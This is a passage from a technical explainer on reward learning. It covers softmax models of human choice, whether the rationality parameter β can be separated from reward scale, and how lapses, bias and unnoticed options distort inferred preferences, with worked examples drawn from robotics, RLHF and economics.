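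### Why a softmax at all?

One derivation of the softmax rule comes from economics. Suppose each option's value is the sum of a part the learner can model, Q, and a part only the demonstrator can see, and the demonstrator always chooses the option with the highest total. If the hidden parts are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread σ, the choices follow a softmax with β = 1/σ. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive and say economists make them largely to keep the calculations simple.

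In this account, which economists call random utility, the demonstrator makes no mistakes. A walker who goes left may want to see what is there today. The bonus in soft values makes sense here because a walker who reaches the second fork can take whichever branch they prefer at that moment. If the randomness is error, a second equally good branch adds no value. So the choice between optimal and soft values depends partly on whether the noise represents mistakes or preferences that the learner cannot see.

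The maximum-entropy derivation assumes less about the demonstrator. It uses the distribution that assumes the least beyond some known facts, so the distribution mainly describes the learner's ignorance. Ziebart and colleagues show that their 2010 version has the smallest worst-case log loss among models given only the average features. This guarantee is about predicting actions, so the fitted weights may still differ from the demonstrator's real preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the softmax for someone who settles for a result that is, on average, close enough to the best. The larger the shortfall that person accepts, the lower β is.

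A softmax also follows if deciding is costly. Suppose a person sets the probabilities p of their choices to maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) + \frac{1}{\beta} H(p)$$

where H is entropy. Choosing more decisively improves the first term but reduces the second, and the best compromise is the softmax. Rawat and Rust question why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. They point to a 2015 result by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the cost of finding out about the options. That result covers a single decision. Over a series of decisions the person would learn along the way, and a model would have to keep track of their beliefs.

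β means something different in each derivation. It may reflect how varied the hidden wishes are, how much loss a person tolerates, or how expensive information is. The same value could describe a careful person with changeable tastes or a hurried person with fixed ones.

### The trouble with near-duplicates

The softmax also has a justification in mathematical psychology, Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a desirability score, and the probability of choosing it is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) note that making this score an exponential function of reward is a further assumption.

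The axiom gives implausible probabilities when some options are nearly identical. If one route passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, a softmax over trajectories gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more right-hand routes that barely differ from the existing one lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person has gained no real alternative. This problem is hard to avoid with robot movements, because almost any path has countless others a few millimetres away. The random-utility derivation also fails here, because the hidden values of the right-hand routes are not independent. Someone who feels like going right today will like all three of them better.

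This complicates Ziebart and colleagues' argument about branching. Equal probability for all three paths seems sensible if the two branches on the right of the maze are really different routes, but the 50–25–25 split looks better if they just go around two sides of the same hedge.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy, which they call LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by its total similarity to all the available ones:

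$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

The similarity s is highest for trajectories with identical features and decreases as their features become more different. Three identical routes on the right each get a third of their former weight, so the probability of the left route returns to 0.5.

In an online test of this, people picked a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this second group, the ordinary softmax predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The group had only 37 people, but their choices differed significantly from the softmax prediction and not from the LESS prediction. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted.

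The flaw also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If the demonstrated path has many close neighbours, softmax divides the probability among them all, so the path gets less and the learner draws too weak a conclusion from it. The learner becomes too confident when the path lies in a sparse region. In simulations, each model inferred rewards best from demonstrations generated by that same model, so the advantage of LESS depends on whether people choose the way it assumes.

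Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a mug. The learner could not consider every possible movement, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier estimates from a single demonstration when the samples were small. When the learner pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the ordinary softmax was steadier. The true preferences were unknown, so neither result shows which model was more accurate.

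### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

A demonstration is only one way to reveal a preference. Jeon and colleagues showed that many others fit the same formula if the learner specifies what the person could have done and what each option means for the robot's behaviour:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here c is the person's choice, ψ(c) is the robot trajectory that it stands for, and r is the reward of that trajectory.

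| Feedback | What the person could choose | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | The trajectory shown |
| Correction | Any push on the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to include the push |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Stay put, or carry on as planned |

Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that carrying on would be 2 units better or 2 units worse than stopping. At β = 1, the person would press the switch with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. After a press, the robot's probability that carrying on was worse rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the robot had ignored the person's option of not pressing the switch, it would have learned nothing from the press.

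Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options a person had in mind. For corrections, the options also include many pushes that are almost identical. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, and the learner combines different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods.

### Two options at a time in language models

The comparison row of the table is the basis of current preference learning for language models, usually as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score. With only two options the softmax becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the standard training loss for one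 comparison:

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Here r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the rejected one. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss over a fixed set of comparisons, which produces a point estimate of the reward.

The formula contains no β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every comparison. If the raters are very consistent, the network can represent this by spreading its scores further apart. β does appear in the next stage of RLHF, which trains the language model to earn high scores, but it has a different meaning there. In the pipeline that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, β is the weight of a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, not a measure of how reliably people choose.

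*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) brings back the rationality parameter β and sets it for each comparison according to how reliable the judgement is likely to be. The loss multiplies the score difference by that comparison's β. If two answers currently have equal scores, a judgement with β = 0.2 pulls their scores apart a fifth as strongly as one with β = 1. A low β can weaken the effect of a biased judgement but, as with the smoker, no positive β can reverse it.

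## If people do choose by softmax, can noise and reward be separated?

Even if people chose exactly by softmax, unlimited observations of their choices would reveal only the product of β and the reward. Wherever the softmax multiplies the two, raising β has the same effect as widening the gaps between rewards, which is why reward models in RLHF can omit β.

Suppose a person chooses one of two options 8 times in 10. With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap in value. The odds here are 4 to 1, so

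$$\beta \times \text{gap} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

A β of 1 and a gap of 1.39 fit this person perfectly, and so do a β of 2 and a gap of 0.69. More observations would show whether the true frequency is nearer 80% or 81%, but would not favour either pair.

For sequences of decisions, the proof takes two lines. Multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c:

$$Q_{cR}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[cR(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{cR}(s',a')\right] \;\Rightarrow\; Q_{cR} = c\,Q_R$$

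$$\frac{\beta}{c}\,Q_{cR}(s,a) = \beta\,Q_R(s,a)$$

The first line holds because multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves the best plan unchanged and multiplies its total by that factor. The second line shows that the exponents in the softmax stay the same, so every choice probability does too. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies competitive games, calls this a "multiplicative scale ambiguity". Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a very rational player with little at stake from an erratic player with a lot at stake.

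We therefore can't tell how noisy a person's choices are from a value such as β = 1 unless we also know how large the rewards are. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) simulated people's comparisons in tasks with very different reward totals. To make the simulated people about equally noisy in every task, it rescaled each reward until the average preference probability was 0.9.

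Observing the person in new environments does not help. The proof makes no assumption about the layout of the maze, so a person with reward R and parameter β would behave exactly like a person with cR and β/c in any maze. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward up to an added constant, but they assume that the learner already knows the weight on entropy, which corresponds to 1/β. If that weight is unknown, multiplying it and the reward by the same number gives another solution.

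### Soft values need a matching bonus

With soft values, a change in reward scale can be exactly offset by a change in β only if the weight on entropy is 1/β. Doubling the reward and halving β then doubles the entropy bonus along with the rest of the value, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a softmax with an adjustable β but gives entropy a weight of 1 whatever β is. In the maze with the gate, when each move has a reward of −1 and β is 1, the walker goes right with probability 0.67 whether the entropy weight is 1/β or 1. When each move has a reward of −2 and β is 0.5, the probability is still 0.67 with a weight of 1/β but falls to 0.59 with a weight of 1.

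With enough data, a learner could use this difference to separate β from the size of the reward. But it would be relying on the formula's assumption that one unit of entropy is worth exactly one unit of reward, and there is no obvious reason that should be true of a person. The formulas for comparisons contain no entropy bonus, so there doubling β again has exactly the same effect as doubling the reward.

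### Fixing the scale

One way to fix the scale is to assume that some reward is known. In the corridor and in Baker and colleagues' mazes, a straight move has a reward of −1. If a walker chooses correctly 8 times in 10 when a mistake wastes one move, β is 1.39 per move. This assumes that everyone minds a move equally. Someone with a sore foot, who minds each step twice as much, will make fewer wasteful moves and appear to be a more careful planner.

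Another way is to fix the size of the reward itself. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner can consider only weight vectors of length 1, as *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) does. Suppose a person tidying a kitchen gives speed a weight of 3 and unbroken glasses a weight of 4, and has a β of 0.4. Only the products, 1.2 and 1.6, affect their behaviour. Since the vector (3, 4) has length 5, the learner reports weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a β of 2. In general, if w is the person's true weight vector,

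$$\beta_{\text{fitted}} = \beta\,\lVert w \rVert$$

so the fitted β also absorbs how much the person cares about the task. If they tidy their grandmother's kitchen next, and both weights double, the fitted β rises to 4 although they are no better at tidying. The choice of norm matters too. If the learner makes the weights add up to 1 instead, the fitted β for the first kitchen is 2.8.

A Bayesian learner can leave the scale unfixed and rely on its prior. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 2, every gap between 0 and 10 is equally likely, and the person again chooses one option 8 times in 10. After unlimited data, a β of 1 is twice as probable as a β of 2. This is because the data confine the product of β and the gap to a tiny interval around 1.39, and the matching interval of gaps is half as wide at β = 2, so it had half the prior probability. If the prior is instead spread evenly over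 the logarithm of the gap, the two values of β remain equally probable. More data would not change either result, so a prior that looks neutral can by itself determine which β the learner finds more probable.

β can be estimated with a calibration task, where the reward is already known. Ghosal and colleagues give people a reward to pursue, collect their feedback, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. If a person picks the better of two options 8 times in 10 when it is worth one more point, β is 1.39 per point. If they also pick one option 8 times in 10 in a second task, a learner using this β infers that this option is also worth one point more than the other.

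This inference assumes that β is the same in both tasks, and that people care about the assigned points as they would about a real reward of that size. If someone finds the calibration task dull, the learner will estimate too low a β for them and then overestimate how much they care about outcomes in the other task.

Another option is to fix β for a reference person and measure everyone else against them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) does this for people who compare a language model's answers. It models β as a function of facts about the annotator, such as age, with one fixed part and one part that the learner estimates. For example, β might be 1 plus an unknown number times years of experience. A beginner then has a β of 1 by definition, and all rewards are on the beginner's scale.

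Liu and colleagues point out that β and the reward would be indistinguishable without the fixed part. The estimated part must also be unable to reproduce the fixed part. Adding a second constant for the learner to estimate would bring back the ambiguity. The fixed part also determines the sign of β, which Liu and colleagues allow to be negative for annotators who tend to choose the worse answer. Without the fixed part, these annotators would be indistinguishable from sensible annotators with the opposite preferences.

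### Estimating both at once

Once something fixes the scale, Bayes' rule can handle both unknowns together. If D is the observed behaviour, and the prior treats the reward and β as independent,

$$P(R,\beta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R,\beta)\,P(R)\,P(\beta)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(R \mid D) = \int P(R,\beta \mid D)\,d\beta$$

The first formula gives the joint posterior. The second integrates it over β to give the marginal posterior of the reward. Integrating over R instead gives the marginal posterior of β.

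Suppose the learner in the corridor example is given the reward for each move, −1, but not β, which measures how careful the walker is. Its prior gives equal probability to β = 0.5 and β = 5, and equal probability to the café and the library as the goal. The walker makes the same false start as before, one step left and then three steps right. The table shows the joint posterior, with the marginal probability of the café in the last column.

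| After | Café, β = 0.5 | Library, β = 0.5 | Café, β = 5 | Library, β = 5 | Café, either β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moves | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One step left | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Return to square 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Step right to square 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Arrival at the café | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

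After the first step, the best explanation is a careful walker heading for the library. Once the walker turns round, a β of 5 is very improbable for either goal, because a careful walker would not go one way and then the other. The learner therefore infers that the walker is erratic before it can infer where they are going.

It can do this because the penalty for each move is known. If the penalty were unknown, an erratic walker with a penalty of 1 per move would be indistinguishable from a walker with a β of 5 and a penalty of only 0.1.

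In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) tested joint estimation on simulated people steering a robot across a grid with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. They fixed the scale by giving the preference weights a norm of 1. After 20 demonstrations, joint estimation recovered preferences more accurately than a learner that assumed a wrong level of expertise. It also estimated expertise more accurately than a learner that assumed the wrong preferences, most clearly for people of medium and high expertise.

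These baselines were easy to beat because the experimenters deliberately had them assume the expertise level of a different group, so a novice might be treated as an expert. In the main comparisons, the joint learner also had the true answer among its hypotheses, and it performed worse when the true answer was missing.

The joint learner could recognise people of low expertise, but after 20 demonstrations it could not tell a β of 0.1 from a β of 0.2 (Carreno-Medrano and colleagues give these as temperatures of 10 and 5). This is not surprising, because when two options differ in value by 1, the better one has a probability of 0.52 at the lower β and 0.55 at the higher. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 1,600 such choices. The estimates did improve with up to 40 demonstrations. A parameter can be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, and still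 be hard to estimate from a realistic amount of data.

### When the scale matters

The scale of the reward doesn't matter if the aim is only to rank policies for one person, because multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which of two policies is better. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the wrong β still recovers the right ranking if the softmax model is otherwise correct.

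The scale does matter when the inferred reward has to be weighed against something outside it. Suppose a person chooses the better of two options 8 times in 10, and a robot can correct each wrong choice, but with a delay that lowers the person's reward by one unit. Each correction gains the person the difference in reward between the two options. That difference is 1.39 if β is 1, so the correction is worth the delay, but only 0.69 if β is 2, so it is not.

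Combining the preferences of several people raises the same problem. Ana and Ben share an office. Ana chooses music over silence 8 times in 10, and Ben chooses silence over music 6 times in 10. If both have a β of 1, music is worth 1.39 more than silence to Ana and 0.41 less to Ben, so music gives the higher total. If Ana's β is 4 and Ben's is still 1, music is worth only 0.35 more to her, and silence gives the higher total. Their choices are equally likely in both cases, so we can't tell from them which option has the higher total.

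Noise and reward are easier to separate if the learner can assume that all the behaviour comes from one reward. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 8 times in 10 when comparing them, but only 6 times in 10 when demonstrating, because the controls are awkward. The β for comparisons must then be 3.4 times the β for demonstrations, however much the options differ in reward. Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate β for each type of feedback, whereas *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a single β for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. A single β would treat this person's demonstrations as more reliable than they are, or the comparisons as less reliable.

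The same reasoning gives the relative reliability of several people who share a reward, but the result depends on how strictly they share it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each demonstrator as pursuing a common reward plus a personal deviation. If the deviation can take any form, it could equal the common reward. The demonstrator's total reward would then be doubled, which gives the same choice probabilities as doubling their β.

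Finally, the scale affects how confident the learner becomes, because a higher β makes the same behaviour count as stronger evidence. A robot that asks for help when it is unsure would ask too rarely if its assumed β were too high for the size of the rewards it considers.

### The same problem in economics

Economists and market researchers met this problem long before reward learning existed. Their logit models of choice are the random-utility form of the softmax, and they call β the *scale*. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that a logit model estimates only the product of the scale and a person's tastes. Many analysts set the scale to 1, but the coefficients they estimate are still this product.

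This causes trouble when analysts compare groups. Suppose they model how commuters in two cities choose between routes. The coefficients are −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per euro in the first city, and −0.05 and −0.25 in the second. People in the second city may care half as much about both time and money, or a confusing survey may have made their answers noisier. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two sets of coefficients differ by more than a common factor, which analysts can use before concluding that tastes differ.

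In this example they do not. A minute is worth 0.20 euros in both cities, because the scale cancels when one coefficient is divided by another. Economists can often work with such ratios, known as willingness to pay, without knowing the scale. But willingness to pay is measured in money, and a euro may matter more to one person than to another.

Later researchers tried to separate scale from taste within a single population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model in which consumers can differ both in their tastes and in how randomly they choose, and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. Hess and Rose argue that such models cannot separate the two. Doubling a person's scale doubles all their coefficients, so differences in scale show up as correlations between coefficients across people. Differences in how much people care about everything would produce the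 same correlations. Hess and Rose attribute the newer models' better fit to their more flexible distributions.

They make an exception for models that link scale to measured facts about the person or the situation, but they warn that differences in taste can affect the scale there too. For example, in Liu and colleagues' model of annotators, a group may get a higher rationality estimate because it cares more about the quality of the answers.

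### Potential shaping and other ambiguities

Even when β is known, behaviour does not fully determine the reward. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, where γ is 1, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the café. For a café-goer, a step towards the café now has reward 0, standing still has reward −1, and a step away has reward −2. Along any route the added terms cancel except for the first and the last, so the total reward of every route from square 3 to the café rises by exactly 2. The walker's choices stay the same, so the learner cannot determine whether the walker dislikes all walking or only walking away from the café.

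Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n undetermined. If β is also unknown, n + 1 are undetermined.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a given β, softmax behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change. The second change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average reward the same. For example, if a gate is equally likely to be open or closed, the reward for finding it open can rise by as much as the reward for finding it closed falls. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate,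 2023) states that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive constant.

That result holds for a single environment. Moving reward between the gate's open and closed outcomes can change which policy is best if the odds of finding the gate open change. Potential shaping can also change the best policy if the discount factor changes, but changing the reward's scale never does.

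Behaviour in a second environment can therefore help resolve these ambiguities, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, but not the scale. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the theorem's condition into a test on the rank of a matrix, which a program can compute from the transition rules and discount factors. They also find that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of demonstrators in different environments can determine an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant.

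*TRAIL-IRL* (2026) uses conventions to choose one reward from all those that fit. It centres the reward within each state, which removes the ambiguity from shaping, and then scales it to a norm of 1. Under these conventions, behaviour determines both the reward and β unless every action is equally likely. In that case the centred reward is zero and can't be rescaled to a norm of 1. The person may have no preferences, or may have strong preferences and a β of zero.

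## What does the fitted parameter measure when the errors are of another kind?

A program that fits a softmax to someone's choices returns a value of β even if the person does not choose by softmax. With unlimited data, it settles on the β and the reward whose predictions come closest to the person's real behaviour, but neither has to be close to the truth.

Statisticians established this for models in general. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) studied where a Bayesian posterior ends up when the model is wrong. White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) found that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a definite value, which may not be the one the statistician wanted. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) explains that both methods converge to the parameters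 with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the process that produced the data.

This divergence measures how badly a model predicts what a person does. For each possible action, take the logarithm of its real probability divided by its probability under the model. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the person really takes each action:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

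Here p is the real probability and q is the model's. The divergence is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. If a person picks the better of two options 71% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.026 per choice. A typical record of 100 such choices is about 14 times as probable under the real probabilities as under the model's.

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed behaviour most probable, and with enough data those are the ones with the lowest divergence. Because the data eventually outweigh the prior, the posterior concentrates on the same parameters unless the prior ruled them out.

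The posterior also narrows as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right, so a learner can become certain of a wrong value. Its width may be a misleading measure of uncertainty even about the closest value. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, a model assumes that measurements have a variance of 1. If the true variance is much larger, the posterior still converges on the right mean, but it is so narrow that its 95% interval will usually miss that mean.

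Berk showed that the posterior may never settle if several values are equally close. Suppose a person likes a café and a library equally and tosses a coin each day to choose between them. A learner with β = 2 considers only two possibilities, that the café is worth 1 more or that the library is. Each visit to the café multiplies the odds in its favour by e², and each visit to the library divides them by e². After 100 days, a lead of ten visits for one place is not unusual and gives odds of about 500 million to one. A few months later the lead may have reversed, and the odds will favour the other place just as strongly.

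### Lapses

Suppose a person chooses between two options by softmax with β = 2, except that 10% of the time they pick at random. Half of the random picks are right, so the person is right at most 95% of the time, however much is at stake. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the same rule, with a lapse rate of 5% lowering the ceiling to 97.5%.

| Gap in value | Better option chosen, no lapses | Better option chosen, 10% lapses | β that the last figure implies |
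|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.7 |

No single β fits all four rows. If a learner knows the gaps and sees equal numbers of choices at 0.5 and at 4, the best-fitting β is 0.82. This value predicts that the person chooses the better option 96% of the time at the large gap, which is nearly right, and 60% at the small gap, where the actual rate is 71%. After 10,000 choices at each gap, the posterior for β is concentrated near 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.013, even though the person's β is 2 whenever they are paying attention.

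Lapses can distort the inferred reward in either direction. If the learner calibrates β on choices with a gap of 0.5, it estimates β at 1.8. It then infers a gap of 1.7 when the true gap is 4 and, because of the ceiling, also when the true gap is 40, so it underestimates how much the most important outcomes matter to the person. If it calibrates on choices with a gap of 4, it estimates β at 0.7 and infers a gap of 1.2 when the true gap is 0.5, so it overestimates the strength of trivial preferences.

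Perception researchers have long dealt with lapses. They fit a curve, the psychometric function, to how often an observer answers correctly as a signal gets stronger, and the curve's steepness plays much the same role as β. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who does six blocks of 50 trials and answers the first 49 trials of the easiest block correctly. On the last trial of that block, the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to approach 100%, this one trial in 300 cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A steep curve gives a miss on such an easy trial almost no probability, so the fit can only make the miss more likely by flattening the whole curve. If the fit includes a small lapse rate, the slope hardly changes.

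In simulations with lapse rates of up to 5%, Wichmann and Hill found that ignoring lapses could lower the estimated slope by as much as 30%. Increasing the number of trials from 120 to 960 narrowed the range of the estimates but did not reduce the bias, so the true value was often outside the 95% interval. Fitting the lapse rate as well, within a range of 0 to 6%, removed nearly all the bias once there were enough trials. Assuming a fixed lapse rate worked only if it was within about one percentage point of the real one.

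A lapse rate is harder to estimate in reward learning, because Wichmann and Hill knew how strong each signal was, while a reward learner usually has to infer the gaps in value between options. If a person never chooses the same option more than 95% of the time, they may sometimes lapse, or they may never have faced a choice with a large enough gap.

A fixed lapse rate can also be wrong. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained 17 rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The estimated lapse rate was 0.21 for clicks alone, 0.17 for flashes alone and 0.06 for both together. When they assumed one lapse rate for all three conditions, the rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than is mathematically possible. This result disappeared when they gave each condition its own rate.

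Pisupati and colleagues then changed the reward for one of the two responses, and only the lapses associated with that response changed. They conclude that the rats were exploring, trying an action because they were unsure what it was worth. If so, many of these errors were not strictly lapses, because they depended on the rewards. A learner that treated them as meaningless would discard evidence about what the rats valued.

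Fixing β in advance does not avoid the problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a Bayesian reward learner on four simulated demonstrators, ranging from random to optimal, using four values of β for each. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality seemed better than overestimating it, though the effect also depended on the number of demonstrations. One plausible reason is that a high β makes mistakes so improbable that the learner changes the inferred reward to explain them instead of treating them as mistakes.

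### Choices of unequal difficulty

In the lapse example, a learner that is given the gaps can detect that the model fits badly, but if it has to infer them, its estimates can be wrong even when the model fits perfectly.

Suppose a person chooses between two lunches, A and B, and between two insurance policies, C and D. Lunch A is worth 1 more than B, and the choice is easy, so β is 3. Policy C is worth 2 more than D, but insurance is hard to compare, so β is 1. The person chooses A 95% of the time and C 88% of the time.

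| | True gap | True β | β × gap | Gap inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C over D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A learner that assumes the same β for both choices infers gaps in the ratio 3 to 2, whatever value of β it assumes, but the true ratio is 1 to 2. The learner's predictions match both frequencies exactly, so the divergence is zero and more observations of the same kind would never reveal the error.

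The learner still recommends A and C, but its error matters when the person cannot have both. Suppose an employer offers A with D, or B with C, and the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts. The person would be better off by 1 with B and C, but the learner recommends A and D because it overestimates how much the person cares about lunch. Asking the person to choose between the packages would help, because if their β is positive for that choice, they will pick B with C more than half the time, and no single β can explain all three results.

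Taking the ratio of two coefficients, as economists do with the commuters in two cities, does not help here, because the scale cancels only if it is the same for both.

*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) provides direct evidence that β changes with circumstances. It fitted an inverse temperature to the choices of people solving puzzles under different time limits. The fitted value rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount. A reward learner that assumed a constant β would infer that people care less about whatever they have to decide in a hurry.

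An obvious remedy is to let β vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant with a function β(s) of the state. The probability of a path ξ then becomes

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{-\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, c(s)}$$

where c(s) is the cost of passing through state s. This brings back the ambiguity between noise and reward, but now separately for every state. Doubling β and halving the cost in one state changes nothing, so one person's behaviour cannot show whether they are careless about a square or do not mind it. Lerner therefore assumes that several people have the same costs and differ only in β(s). Even then, their behaviour cannot show whether a square is cheap or everyone is equally careless there. Lerner reports that the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid, but did not carry out the planned tests on people.

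*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also lets β vary from one comparison to the next. If β were set to 3 for lunch and 1 for insurance, the learner would recover the true gaps. But it could not confirm those values from the choice frequencies, because a β of 1 for both would fit them equally well.

### When the favoured action is the mistake

People are less consistent when they have lapses or face difficult choices, but they still choose the better of two options more often than the worse one. If a person has a systematic bias, the action they take most often may be a mistake.

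Suppose the smoker who would rather abstain values abstaining at 1 more than smoking, but smokes on 9 days out of 10. If a learner were given this difference and fitted β without allowing negative values, the best fit would be 0. The model would then describe the smoker as choosing at random, although their behaviour is highly regular. A learner that instead used a β of 2, estimated from the person's other choices, would infer that smoking is worth 1.1 more than abstaining.

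Most people are biased in some choices and not in others. Suppose someone makes equal numbers of two kinds of choice, and the better option is worth 1 more in both. They choose correctly 95% of the time in one kind, but only 30% of the time in the other because of a bias. Overall they are right 62.5% of the time, so the best-fitting β is 0.51. That value describes someone who is rather careless about everything, which doesn't fit this person. The fixed-goal model M1 had a low fitted β for a similar reason, since it could represent a change of goal only as carelessness.

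A low β makes each choice weaker evidence, so the learner is more cautious when there are only a few observations. With many observations, a low β makes the learner infer stronger preferences, because it takes a larger reward gap to explain the same choice frequency. If the learner uses a β of 0.51 to infer rewards from the same behaviour, it concludes that the better option is worth 5.8 more in the unbiased choices and 1.7 less in the biased ones. With a β of 2.9, which is correct for the unbiased choices, it would infer 1 more and 0.3 less. Both values of β give the wrong sign for the biased choices, but the lower one makes the wrong preference look almost six times as strong.

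False beliefs also produce errors of this kind. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off to one side. The reward learner had to infer where the pad was. If it assumes that players steer almost perfectly, it will tend to place the pad too close to where they crash. Recruiting more players would not correct this if they all fall short on the same side.

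### Options the person did not notice

A person can also choose perfectly from the options they know about and still mislead the learner. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

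The error arises because the learner includes in the softmax denominator a packet that the shopper never considered. A shopper who sees only one packet will buy it every time, but the softmax gives a probability of 1 only if β times the gap is infinite. The inferred liking for flashy packaging therefore keeps growing with each purchase. If the learner were given the fact that the shopper would prefer the cheap packet, and fitted β instead, it would get 0. The model can attribute the purchases only to irrationality or a liking for the packaging, and the shopper has neither.

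Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own list of options, and the learner interpreted it using a different list. The researchers measured regret as the reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Regret can be negative because the wrong list sometimes happens to lead to a better plan.

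| Did the person have the best option? | Learner's list compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

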